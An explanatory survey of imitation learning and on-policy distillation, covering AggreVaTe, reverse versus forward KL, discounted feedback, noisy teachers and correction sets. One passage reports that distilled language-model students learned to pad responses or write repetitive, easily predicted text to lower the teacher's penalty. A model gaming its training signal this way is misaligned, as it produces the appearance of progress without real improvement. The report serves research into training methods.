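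Engineers often fit a model that predicts the cost-to-go and have the learner choose the action with the lowest prediction. If the learner tries actions uniformly at random during training, its regret against the teacher is at most about 2T√(|A|ε), where T is the number of steps, |A| is the number of actions, and ε is the amount by which the model's squared error exceeds the best achievable. With 100 steps, 4 actions and an ε of 0.0001, the bound is 4. Because of the square root, making the bound ten times smaller requires an ε a hundred times smaller.

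On the narrow road between the cliffs, e_N is large, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee. A better algorithm cannot always remove this difficulty. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that when the teacher is outside the policy class and the task has no special structure, no method can be guaranteed to learn efficiently, even if it observes the true rewards and can ask for the teacher's exact value for any action. They describe this as a limit on computation, but they also give an algorithm that makes statistically optimal use of the data.

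### AggreVaTe with neural networks

*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to neural networks. This version, AggreVaTeD, updates the network by gradient descent after each batch of runs and doesn't need to store earlier data. The update makes actions with a low cost-to-go more likely. The theorem above no longer applies, because the loss is not convex in the network's parameters.

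Sun and colleagues also analysed how much faster a learner can improve when given the cost-to-go of an optimal teacher. In their example, the states form a binary tree and only the final states have costs. Each query, starting at the root, rules out half of the remaining tree, so the total regret over training is of order log S for S states. For a tree of 20 levels, S is about a million and log S is about 14. Any reinforcement learning method without a teacher has a total regret of at least order √(SN) after N episodes. If the cost-to-go estimates are noisy but correct on average, AggreVaTeD's regret grows with √N but still depends on S only through powers of log S.

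In simulation, AggreVaTeD scored 25% higher than its teacher at balancing a pole, 5.8% higher at swinging up a two-link arm and 5.4% higher on a two-legged walker. On a one-legged hopper it reached 97% of the teacher's score. These figures are for the best policy found so far in training.

Sun and colleagues also trained networks to work out the structure of handwritten algebra from images, and scored them by the share of symbols they linked correctly. A recurrent network, which can remember earlier inputs, scored 0.924 with AggreVaTeD and 0.813 with supervised learning on the teacher's runs. DAgger scored 0.832 in earlier work, but with a different kind of model. A simpler network without memory scored 0.851 or 0.800 with AggreVaTeD, depending on the type of gradient update, so the recurrent network's memory may explain much of the advantage over DAgger. The comparison with supervised learning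 changed both the loss and the training states, so it does not isolate the effect of either.

### Better than the teacher, but only by one step

AggreVaTe can outperform a flawed teacher because it trains the learner to choose actions that lower the teacher's cost-to-go. However, it evaluates only one departure from the teacher at a time. Suppose the teacher's route costs 10, and a shortcut that costs 4 requires two turns in a row that the teacher never makes. The first turn has a cost-to-go of 12, because the teacher would go back after it, while staying on the route has a cost-to-go of 10. The learner therefore stays on the route and never discovers the shortcut.

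*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) addresses this by letting the learner plan several steps ahead and using the teacher's cost-to-go only for what comes afterwards. With two steps of planning, the learner in this example would find the shortcut. One step is enough if the cost-to-go is that of an optimal policy. If the estimate is off by ε, choosing greedily can lose on the order of ε times the effective horizon, or about 10 when ε = 0.1 and the effective horizon is 100 steps.

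### Why the future term is noisy

The local term requires only the teacher's answer in each state the learner visits. When there are few enough actions, engineers can average over the learner's choices exactly. The future term depends on what happens afterwards, so they must estimate it from sampled runs. On path A, the number of mismatches in a run averages 2, but its standard deviation is about 1.3 if the errors are independent. About 11% of runs contain no mismatches, which would make A look better than B. Longer runs add more noise to the estimate for every earlier action.

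Czarnecki and colleagues tested this in 1,000 random grid worlds. They increased the number of actions from 4 to about 4,000 by adding ones that did not move the agent. Learning slowed drastically when the method estimated both terms from sampled actions. Computing the local term exactly and sampling only the future term restored the speed without changing the objective. Noise can remain a problem even when an estimate is correct on average. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *GR-OPD* that an estimate based on feedback summed over a whole run is correct on average, but they found that training directly on a discounted version of that sum was unstable.

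### The price of knowing the cost-to-go

Using the cost-to-go requires more information than asking what the teacher would do. Someone has to record the true costs, which is impossible if only the teacher knows the objective and cannot put numbers on it. The teacher must also be able to take over in whatever state the learner has reached. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) notes that this access takes either computation in a simulator or a person's time.

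Counting later consequences also takes more runs. A run of 100 steps can give DAgger 100 labelled states, but it gives AggreVaTe only one estimate of the cost-to-go. Cheng and colleagues calculate that, unless the system can be restarted from any state, AggreVaTe needs more iterations than a mismatch loss by a factor equal to the effective horizon.

OVI, the algorithm by Viano and colleagues described earlier, does not need to observe costs, but its guarantee requires many queries. Their number grows with T⁵ and 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted regret.

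The learner can also estimate the cost-to-go from the teacher's recorded runs, but this brings back covariate shift. Cheng and colleagues tested this approach on five simulated control tasks, with value estimates that explained more than 97% of the variance in every task. Two methods that relied on these estimates, including the one from *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, outperformed the teacher on a pendulum and a reaching arm. On a hopper and two walkers, they did worse than reinforcement learning without a teacher. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates in states that the teacher's runs did not cover.

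Their own method, LOKI, first minimises immediate mismatch for a small, randomly chosen number of rounds, then switches to reinforcement learning on the true cost. It doesn't use the teacher's cost-to-go. On the two-dimensional walker, the teacher had been trained with 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. Imitation alone matched it after about 15 iterations but never surpassed it. LOKI improved as quickly at first, then surpassed the teacher and eventually matched a learner that had started from the teacher's own policy. However, its second phase requires the learner to observe the true cost.

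## What have language-model experiments found about immediate and accumulated losses?

Language models make it fairly easy to compare the two losses, because the teacher is another model and can score every token the student writes. This is on-policy distillation. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given each token, based on the prompt and the student's text up to that point.
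3. For each token, the training code takes the log of the student's probability divided by the teacher's.
4. An update makes tokens with a high log-ratio less likely and tokens with a negative one more likely.

As in DAgger, the student's own actions determine which states the teacher comments on. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the log-ratio is about 2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the log-ratio is −0.47. The average log-ratio over the student's choices at one position is the KL divergence from the previous section, also called reverse KL:

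reverse KL = the sum over all tokens of (student's probability) × log(student's probability / teacher's probability).

Forward KL swaps the two models, so it averages over the teacher's choices. The two divergences can rank imperfect students differently. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.495 each and a third 0.01. A student that puts 0.98 on one of the good tokens and 0.01 on each of the others has a reverse KL of 0.63 and a forward KL of 1.59. A student that gives all three tokens equal probability has a reverse KL of 0.91 and a forward KL of 0.36. The first student is therefore better by reverse KL, but the second is better by forward KL because it covers both good tokens, even though it picks the poor one a third of the time.

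The accumulated surrogate loss is the sum of the reverse KL over a response. A discount γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later mismatches count in each token's update. The update uses the token's own log-ratio, plus γ times the next one, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. With γ = 0, only the immediate mismatch counts. With γ = 1, the update follows the full gradient, including the future term from the previous section. With γ = 0.99, a mismatch 100 tokens later has a weight of 37%, and one 500 tokens later has less than 1%.

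### A discount of zero

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) sets the discount γ to zero. The company calls larger values more mathematically correct but found no improvement from them. It gives no scores for those runs. A discount of zero also lets training use partial responses.

Thinking Machines Lab quotes compute figures from the technical report on Qwen3, a family of open models. A model already trained on a teacher's responses scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. In its own experiment, the company used on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts to raise an 8-billion-parameter student's score from 60% to 70%. It estimates that reaching 70% by further training on the teacher's responses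 would have taken about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much computation. These figures compare distillation with other methods, so they do not show which discount is best.

In one of the company's examples, a question asked how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, and the student treated it as arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. Under the immediate loss, the teacher's largest penalties fell on tokens that began the phrases that led to this mistake. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was entirely predictable from the text before it. Accumulating the loss would not have changed that, because the future term passes back only later mismatches, and the wrong answer was not a mismatch.

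### Results that point in different directions

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *β-OPSD*, compared the two losses on Qwen3-1.7B. The teacher was the same model with access to each problem's reference solution, a set-up called self-distillation. The student trained towards a target halfway between its own predictions and the teacher's. The two runs differed only in how they treated later mismatches. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 12 attempts per problem.

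| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.00 | 37.22 | 14.44 |
| Immediate mismatch | 49.44 | 32.78 | 13.06 |
| Accumulated mismatch, γ = 0.99 | 50.56 | 38.33 | 16.67 |

On AIME 2025, training on the accumulated loss produced 20 more correct answers out of 360 than training on the immediate loss. Much of this difference arose because training on the immediate loss lowered the score on all three tests. Compared with no training, the accumulated loss raised the AIME 2025 score by only 1.1 points. The choice of target also mattered. When the student trained towards the teacher's full predictions with the accumulated loss, it scored 47.30, 35.53 and 14.44 on the three tests, no higher on any of them than without training.

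Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, found no benefit from counting later mismatches in the loss. Their student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and for maths they used a separate teacher with 7 billion parameters. They tried discounts of 0.99, 0.995, 0.999 and 0.9999, and none beat the immediate loss on AIME 2024. At 0.995 and 0.999, the student's predictions narrowed to very few tokens and its score fell sharply. Liu and colleagues suspect that noise from hundreds of later tokens obscured the information about each early choice.

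They had more success with Lookahead Group Reward, which looks just one token ahead and adds a bonus for tokens that make the teacher's next prediction more confident. Across six maths and coding tests, it raised the average from 31.6% to 33.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and from 45.8% to 48.4% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The benefit depended on how long responses could be during training. On AIME 2026, the smaller student's score rose from 30.0% to 34.9% with a limit of 39,000 tokens but fell from 32.9% to 27.5% with a limit of 3,000.

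GR-OPD, the method by Wang and colleagues, gives every token in a response the same credit. It computes a discounted average of the teacher's feedback over the response and compares it with the averages for seven other responses to the same prompt. In all five pairings of Qwen3 models tested, students trained with GR-OPD had a higher average score across six maths tests than those trained with the immediate loss. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, neither of which reasoned at length before answering, GR-OPD scored 45.1% and the immediate loss 34.1%. In two other pairings, the teacher reasoned at length but the student was a base model that hadn't been trained to do so. Training with the immediate loss collapsed in both, ending at 8.4% and 10.1%, while GR-OPD reached 29.6% and 24.5%.

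GR-OPD also needed both the discount and the comparison between responses to the same prompt to train stably. When Wang and colleagues trained on the discounted average without the comparison, all five pairings failed. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell, while responses grew towards the limit of 28,672 tokens. Training also became unstable when they kept the comparison but removed the discount.

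These results are weak evidence about the value of later feedback in particular. GR-OPD applies its discount from the start of the response, so at γ = 0.99 the first 300 tokens of a long response supply about 95% of the score. A token at position 5,000 is therefore credited almost entirely for much earlier text. The immediate-loss runs also lacked the comparison between responses, and that comparison may account for part of the gain.

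### Why adding up feedback is noisy

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the variance of the two updates in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*. If log-ratios and gradients are bounded, the variance of the immediate update grows no faster than T² for a response of T tokens, while the variance of the fully accumulated update can grow as fast as T⁴.

These rates come from counting terms. Let R be the largest possible log-ratio and G the largest possible gradient of a token's log-probability. The immediate update adds up T products of one gradient and one log-ratio, so its size is at most TGR and its variance at most T²G²R². The accumulated update multiplies each gradient by a sum of up to T log-ratios, so its size is at most T²GR and its variance at most T⁴G²R². Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the variance bound by 100 for the immediate update and by 10,000 for the accumulated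 one.

Actual noise may grow more slowly than these bounds. If the errors at different tokens are independent and average zero, the variance grows roughly as T for the immediate update and T² for the accumulated one. A discount of γ = 0.99 also lowers the accumulated update's bound, because the weights on later log-ratios add up to at most 100. The bound is then 10,000 times that of the immediate update, however long the response is. Without a discount, the factor for 10,000 tokens is 100 million.

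In small test problems, Fu and colleagues found that noise generally rose with γ. At γ = 1, the policy drifted instead of moving steadily towards its target. The immediate update avoids much of this noise but does not follow the gradient of the accumulated loss, so neither choice is better in every case.

Rare tokens add to the problem. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the log-ratio is 13.1, and it grows without limit as the teacher's probability approaches zero. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses this to prove that two nearly identical distributions of text can produce very different reverse-KL updates. When γ is 1, one such token also affects the credit of every token before it. Wang and colleagues limit this effect by keeping each token's feedback between −5 and 5.

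Noise in the accumulated gradient is not always prohibitive. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes distilling a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one. Updates with the full accumulated gradient reduced the KL divergence over whole responses faster than token-level updates did, and variance-reduction techniques made a large difference. The experiment measured divergence, not task success, so it shows only that the accumulated gradient can effectively reduce the divergence it targets.

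### When a step towards a better teacher lowers the reward

Even without noise, moving towards a better teacher can make the student worse. Agrawal and colleagues prove this with a single choice between three actions. The table shows the probabilities before and after one update with step size 0.1, to a first-order approximation.

| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step | After a forward-KL step |
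|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.386 | 0.410 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.552 | 0.515 |
| Expected reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The updates use the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities, not its parameters. A reverse-KL step lowers the probability of actions whose log-ratio is above the student's average and raises the probability of those below it. The mediocre action loses probability because the teacher rarely chooses it, which gives it a log-ratio of 2.20 against an average of 0.77. Since each action's change is proportional to its current probability, the bad action gains four times as much as the excellent one.

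Agrawal and colleagues also prove that a small reverse-KL step raises the expected reward only if the log-ratio and the reward have a negative covariance under the student's policy. This means that the actions the student takes more often than the teacher must tend to have lower rewards. A higher average reward for the teacher does not guarantee this.

Forward KL avoids the problem in this setting. A step of 0.1 moves every probability a tenth of the way to the teacher's, so the student gains a tenth of the teacher's advantage.

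The harm from reverse KL may be temporary, because both losses are lowest when the student matches the teacher. A student that can match the teacher may still reach an expected reward of 0.325 with either loss. However, very small reverse-KL steps first take it through a policy proportional to the geometric mean of the two models' original probabilities, which has an expected reward of only 0.234. Xu and colleagues' halfway target is the same kind of mixture, so it can also be worse than both the student and a better teacher.

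### DistIL

Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, minimises forward cross-entropy on text that the student wrote. At a fixed position, this equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which measures the teacher's uncertainty and doesn't depend on the student's prediction. DistIL also includes the future term, averaged over the remaining tokens so that it doesn't grow with length. The teacher is a copy of the student that is given extra feedback, such as a correct solution or the error messages from a failed program.

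The proof that each small step improves the reward assumes a fixed state distribution, so it does not cover the future term. Including that term also changes the objective, because the text the student produces affects the teacher's later entropy. Training then favours text after which the teacher is more certain, and even a perfect copy of the teacher could lower this loss by choosing such text more often.

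In experiments, DistIL usually did better than SDPO, a self-distillation method that uses reverse KL and only the local term. After five hours of training on science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO. For Olmo3-7B, the averages were 71.9% and 68.8%. On coding problems, Qwen3-8B solved 48.2% with DistIL and 46.7% with SDPO. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 50.3% on AIME 2025 before training. After training on maths problems that it had failed in all 512 attempts, it scored 55.3% with DistIL and 49.6% with SDPO.

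These comparisons change both the direction of the KL divergence and the treatment of later mismatches. To separate the two, Agrawal and colleagues also trained DistIL without the future term on materials science questions. It did worse than the full version throughout training, and its results varied more. But for Qwen3-8B, DistIL and SDPO were closest in materials science, at 76.2% and 75.9%, so the future term may have done little more there than offset a disadvantage of forward cross-entropy.

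Forward KL did much worse in an experiment by Liu and colleagues. The student's score on AIME 2024 fell towards zero after about 50 updates and did not recover, while training with reverse KL remained stable. Their teacher was a separate model rather than a copy of the student with extra information, so teacher and student could disagree more widely.

### When student and teacher agree on poor text

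A small mismatch means only that the teacher would continue the text in a similar way. If the text already contains a mistake, the most natural continuation may also be wrong, much as the teacher in the earlier driving example steers straight ahead once the car has gone off the cliff.

*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes this problem in reasoning tasks. After a mistake, the teacher's prediction is split between continuing the faulty argument and correcting it. Suppose the teacher continues with probability 0.7 and writes "Wait" with probability 0.3, while the student's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Reverse KL is 0.31, because it gives little weight to a correction that the student almost never makes. Forward KL is 0.78, almost entirely because the student gives that correction so little probability.

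Large mismatches can also occur at tokens that have little to do with the error. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined self-distillation on coding tasks. In 45% to 71% of cases, the largest disagreement fell on text such as comments and other documentation, not on the program's logic. The token with the largest disagreement was the main cause of failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases. It could still influence the code that followed, so the feedback may still have been useful.

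Students can also learn to produce text that is easy for the teacher to predict. When Liu and colleagues multiplied their bonus for the teacher's confidence by ten, the student tended to write repetitive text, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 46.7% to 37.1%. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* reports a related problem, in which students pad responses or cut them short instead of reasoning better.

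Averaging the feedback can encourage padding. Suppose a response of 100 tokens has a total mismatch of 20, or 0.2 per token. Adding 900 repetitive tokens on which the models agree perfectly leaves the total at 20 but reduces the average to 0.02. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of effect explains why responses grew longer in their undiscounted runs, where the teacher's score became more closely linked to length and less closely linked to correctness.

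Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. This argument is more convincing for the total over a whole response, where the penalty for an early mistake remains whatever the student writes next. The argument does not hold for an average, because predictable text can dilute the penalty.

### What could explain the disagreement

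*The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* describes published results on the method as wildly inconsistent. The experiments on later feedback differ in several ways at once.

| Source | Teacher | Later feedback used | Result compared with immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | A separate Qwen3 model | Discounts above zero | No improvement |
| Xu and colleagues | The student's initial model with the solution | Mainly the next few hundred tokens | Better on three tests |
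| Liu and colleagues | A separate 7-billion-parameter model | Four discounts, from 0.99 to 0.9999 | Never better, and two collapses |
| Wang and colleagues | Separate Qwen3 models | One calibrated score per response | Better in five pairings |
| Agrawal and colleagues | A copy of the student with feedback | Average over the remaining tokens | Better in one subject |

The teacher is one possible explanation. A teacher that is a copy of the student with extra information is likely to make similar predictions to the student, so the log-ratios stay small and their sum is less noisy. Xu and colleagues' halfway target also roughly halves each log-ratio, which reduces the variance to about a quarter. A separate teacher may disagree with the student much more, and a larger one is not necessarily better. When Wang and colleagues replaced a 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 32-billion-parameter one,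 GR-OPD's average fell from 45.1% to 41.8% in one pairing and from 29.6% to 24.5% in another.

Length probably matters too, because the teacher's feedback can become less useful as the student's text grows. Liu and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish responses that a student had begun. A curve fitted to the results starts at an accuracy of about 70% and falls towards a lower limit of 41%, most steeply at about 7,400 tokens. After distillation, the lower limit was 23%. Long openings may simply contain more mistakes, but whatever the cause, an accumulated loss passes feedback on later tokens back to earlier ones. Wang and colleagues found that the teacher's scores distinguished correct from incorrect responses best when they covered only the first 1,500 to 3,000 tokens.

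Length cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Liu and colleagues saw no improvement at γ = 0.99 either, the discount that worked for Xu and colleagues. The estimator may explain some of it. In *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, Zhang (2026) distinguishes how much later feedback a token receives from which alternative tokens the update makes more likely, and notes that discussions of stability sometimes combine the two. Noise reduction also differs. Wang and colleagues compare each response with others to the same prompt, and Agrawal and colleagues average over the remaining tokens, whereas Liu and colleagues use a plain discounted sum.

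The student's earlier training can also change the result. When Liu and colleagues distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been trained extensively on reasoning, the student improved at first but then got worse. They suggest that Thinking Machines Lab had more stable results because its student was a base model with only supervised training added. Xu and colleagues also used an already trained Qwen3-1.7B, and the immediate loss made it worse. The accumulated loss may therefore have looked better in Xu and colleagues' experiments partly because the immediate loss was a weak baseline for that student.

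Xu and colleagues' experiment is still the clearest comparison, because it keeps the student, teacher and target the same. Repeating it with a separate teacher and several response lengths would help show whether the benefit depends on self-distillation.

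## What happens when the teacher is noisy, mistaken or better informed?

Most of the guarantees so far compare the learner with the teacher's observed behaviour, so the teacher's errors become part of the target. A teacher may make random mistakes, give useful guidance without identifying the best action, or act on information the learner doesn't have. These problems need different remedies, and the learner can't always tell which one it faces.

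### Random slips in recorded runs

A teacher can know the right action and still sometimes do something else. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model this by replacing the intended action with noise with probability η. The observed policy is then

(1 − η) × the clean teacher's policy + η × the noise,

where the noise gives each action a probability in each state. Typing errors in human text roughly fit this description, as does a language model that samples its tokens and occasionally picks a poor one. Sriraman and colleagues compare the learner with the clean teacher, which the learner never observes. By this standard, a perfect copy of the observed policy can be a failure. On the ledge without a rope, a copy of a teacher that slips with probability 0.05 per step would fall on 99.4% of walks of 100 steps.

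A learner that knows η and the noise can correct for them. It mixes the same noise into every candidate policy, then chooses the candidate that makes the recorded runs most probable. As in the log-loss theorem for clean teachers, the number of recordings needed to match the teacher's noisy runs does not depend on the horizon. However, two policies can look alike with noise and still differ greatly without it. To come equally close to the clean teacher, the learner may need more recordings by a factor of about

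(1 − η)^(−(T+2)).

For η = 0.05 and T = 100, the factor is 0.95^(−102), or about 187. For T = 200, it is about 32,000. It stays small only if slips are rare over a whole run, as with η = 0.01 and T = 100, where it is 2.8.

The ledge example shows where this growth comes from. Suppose two candidate policies agree on the first 99 steps and differ on the last. Any earlier slip drops the teacher to the ground, so only 0.95^99 of the recorded walks, or about one in 160, reach the last step. The other recordings can't help the learner choose between the two policies, whatever loss it uses. Sriraman and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that every method that learns only from recordings faces exponential growth in the worst case.

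Querying the teacher avoids this problem because the learner does the walking. If the teacher slips, one answer is wrong, but nobody falls off the ledge. The learner can reach the last step on every walk, where the teacher's answer is right at least 95% of the time, so a few queries are enough to choose between the candidates.

In general, the learner can compare its noise-adjusted policy with the noisy teacher's answers in the states the learner visits. If the policies are deterministic, the gap between the learner's and teacher's noise-free runs is then at most a constant times (1 − η)^(−2) times the measured gap. For η = 0.05, (1 − η)^(−2) is about 1.1, however long the run. The same holds for random policies if the noise doesn't greatly increase the probability of actions that the policies rarely take.

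Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, works much like DAgger, except that the learner acts with a weighted mixture of candidate policies, and candidates that fit the noisy teacher's answers gain weight. To bring the squared Hellinger distance from the clean teacher's runs down to ε, it needs at most about

T² log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²)

runs, where |Π| is the number of candidates. Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps multiplies this by four, compared with about 169 for recordings at η = 0.05. Foster and colleagues' finding that queries don't help in the worst case therefore depends on the teacher being clean.

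### When the learner does not know the noise

A variant called NAILGUN handles unknown noise if the clean teacher is deterministic and its action is always the most common answer. Suppose noise replaces at most a share α of the answers, and no action receives more than a share ρ of the noise. The right answer then has a probability of at least 1 − α and each wrong one at most αρ, so the right answer is sure to be the most common if α(1 + ρ) is below 1. If the noise is spread evenly over ten actions, ρ is 0.1 and α can be as high as 0.9. If the noise always produces the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and α must be below 0.5.

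NAILGUN multiplies a candidate's weight by √((1 − α)/(αρ)) each time the candidate agrees with an answer. In each state, the learner takes the action whose supporting candidates have the most total weight. If it makes a mistake, candidates that together hold at least half the total weight must have disagreed with the clean teacher at some point in the run. On average, the teacher's answers then reduce those candidates' weight relative to the correct policy's.

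The proof limits the total number of runs on which the learner makes mistakes. With α = 0.2, ρ = 0.1 and a million candidates, that total should be only about 49 over all of training, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

### Tests on language models

Sriraman and colleagues tested a simpler version of NAIL that trains by gradient descent and doesn't adjust for the noise. The main difference from standard on-policy distillation is that the student always outputs its most probable token during training instead of sampling one.

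In the first task, a small model added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote down each running total. At each step, the researchers replaced the teacher's digit with a random one with probability 0.2, and after the first wrong digit they made all the rest random. This left only about 0.3% of the recorded solutions free of errors. Behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing useful from more than a million runs, while NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Without the noise, behaviour cloning learned fastest.

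This type of noise favours NAIL. The teacher's answers also became random after the student made a mistake, so a student that sampled its tokens often lost the teacher's help early in a solution. Independent slips, as on the ledge, would not have this effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence for keeping the student on text where the teacher is informative than for the theorem's growth rates. NAIL succeeded with forward KL, reverse KL and mixtures of the two, which suggests that the choice of states mattered more than the choice of divergence. In some of the shorter or less noisy versions, a little noise helped behaviour cloning, probably because the recordings covered more varied states.

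The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The teacher had 1 billion parameters and the student 270 million. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems when sampling at temperature 1. At temperature 4, which spreads probability much more evenly over the tokens, it produced mostly gibberish and solved none. Students trained on the temperature-4 teacher with behaviour cloning or standard on-policy distillation scored zero. According to the paper's main text, only the reverse-KL version of NAIL learned anything, but according to its appendix, both versions surpassed the untrained student's 9.09%.

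A teacher that scores zero because its temperature was raised can still teach, since raising the temperature doesn't change the order of its probabilities. Its most probable token stays the same, and the reverse-KL version uses those probabilities directly. Random errors are easier to remove when the right answer is still the most probable.

### Teachers who disagree but are both right

A teacher's actions can vary for reasons other than error. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) separates the randomness in each teacher's actions from the differences between teachers. For continuous actions, the total variance is the average of the teachers' individual variances plus the variance of their mean actions.

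Suppose one teacher steers 10 degrees left around a tree and another steers 10 degrees right, each with a variance of 1. If the learner sees both equally often, the total variance is 1 + 100 = 101, and 100 of that comes from the teachers' different preferences. A learner that treated this difference as noise and averaged the two angles would steer straight ahead into the tree.

Disagreement can also waste the teachers' time. Many methods query a teacher whenever the learner is uncertain, but a learner that has correctly learned both routes will always look uncertain. The paper's method, APIL, instead queries when it predicts that the learner will make too little progress. In two navigation tasks, this greatly reduced queries without reducing performance. However, training APIL to make that prediction also required the teachers to report the distance to the goal, which gives information about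 the true objective that ordinary action labels don't contain.

### Corrections as sets of acceptable actions

A correction can be useful even if it doesn't specify the best action. Suppose the best speed for a robot is 10, and the teacher can only ask for "a bit faster" or "a bit slower", which the software records as a change of 1. During training, the teacher moves the speed from 2 to 3, from 12 to 11, from 8 to 9 and from 11 to 10. If the robot minimises squared error with the corrected speeds as targets, it learns their average, 8.25. The old correction to 3 still lowers the average, even though the robot passed that speed long ago.

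*From Action Labels to Sets*, by Li and colleagues, proposes CLIC, a method that treats each correction as a set of acceptable actions. In its simplest form, the set contains every action closer to the corrected action than to the robot's original one. The four corrections then require a speed above 2.5, below 11.5, above 8.5 and below 10.5, which leaves the range from 8.5 to 10.5. This range contains the best speed.

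The loss for one correction is

−log(probability that the policy chooses an action in the set).

A policy that chooses an action in the set 20% of the time has a loss of 1.61, and one that always does has a loss of 0, whichever actions in the set it chooses.

A pairwise comparison requires only that 3 be more probable than 2, so a policy that nearly always chooses 0 can satisfy it. This problem disappears if the policy is a single bell curve of fixed width, because the more probable of two actions is then the one nearer the centre. Policies that can represent several separate peaks can satisfy the comparison in many more unhelpful ways.

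When actions have several dimensions, accepting half of all actions is too permissive. One version, CLIC-Half, narrows the accepted set to a cone around the direction of the correction. Another, CLIC-Circular, uses a ball around the corrected action, with a radius proportional to the size of the correction. Shrinking the ball to a point gives the usual exact-action loss.

Li and colleagues prove that repeated corrections in one state eventually leave only optimal actions, which they define as actions the teacher would not correct. The proof assumes that the policy keeps trying the remaining actions, that the teacher has some chance of correcting each bad one, and that the set of actions each correction allows includes an optimal one. If there are several optimal actions, these sets must also have at least one of them in common, or the corrections may rule out every action. In continuous tasks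 the same state rarely recurs, so in practice the method relies on the network to generalise from similar states.

### How well the sets work

The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over four simulated tasks in which a program acted as the teacher. IBC fits the exact corrected action and PVP uses pairwise comparisons. Both train the same kind of policy as CLIC, so these rows give the most direct comparison of the losses.

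| Method | Loss | Accurate actions | Random error in actions | Direction wrong by 45° | Direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC-Half | Set (cone) | 95 | 91 | 88 | 93 |
| CLIC-Circular | Set (ball) | 97 | 94 | 96 | 0 |
| Diffusion policy | Exact action | 96 | 34 | 30 | 2 |
| IBC | Exact action | 58 | 20 | 32 | 18 |
| PVP | Pairwise | 11 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

A diffusion policy that fits the exact action does as well as CLIC when the corrections are accurate, but its success rate falls sharply when they contain errors. CLIC-Circular fails completely when the teacher gives only a direction, because a small ball around a small step in that direction doesn't contain the best action.

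The choice of set therefore has to match the feedback, so engineers need at least a rough idea of how inaccurate the teacher is. In one task with accurate corrections, CLIC-Half did worse when the cone's angle was set above 120 degrees, because the set then included too many bad actions. When the corrections were wrong by 45 degrees, it did worse with settings below 90 degrees, because the set could exclude the best action.

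CLIC can also use corrections to only part of an action. In a task where two arms lift an object together, the teacher corrected one arm at a time. CLIC-Half succeeded in 99% of runs and the diffusion policy in 90%. The exact-action loss also trained the policy to copy whatever the uncorrected arm was doing, while the cone placed little restriction on that arm.

Li and colleagues tested CLIC-Half on a real robot arm, which had to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. It succeeded in 80% of runs from ten difficult starting positions, compared with 30% for the diffusion policy and 10% for IBC. The other two methods trained on data collected while CLIC was learning, which could have put them at a disadvantage. But a version of CLIC trained afterwards on the same fixed data did about as well as the interactive one, so the loss probably accounts for much of the difference.

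The team also used a simpler version of CLIC for two other tasks, without comparing it with other methods. The first was catching a ball, which was too fast for a person to demonstrate. After learning from directional corrections, the robot caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and always within two attempts. The second was pouring marbles from a bottle. The teacher gave full corrections at first and directional ones later, and the success rate reached 90%.

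CLIC learns only when the teacher intervenes, even though a teacher who watches and does nothing may have found the action acceptable.

### A teacher who knows which door is open

Sometimes the teacher's action is right only for someone with the teacher's information. Suppose a robot has to leave a room through one of two doors, one of which is locked. The teacher knows which door is open and walks straight out, but the robot can't tell. Each step of delay carries a penalty of 1, and the robot has 100 steps.

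In the recordings, the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so a clone picks a door at random. If the door is locked, the clone is in a state that no recording contains. The recorded teacher always pushes the door it reaches, so the clone may keep pushing until time runs out. Its expected cost is then 0.5 × 100 = 50. More recordings would not help, because the teacher never tries a locked door. In Spencer and colleagues' yellow-light example, by contrast, the data contained everything the learner needed.

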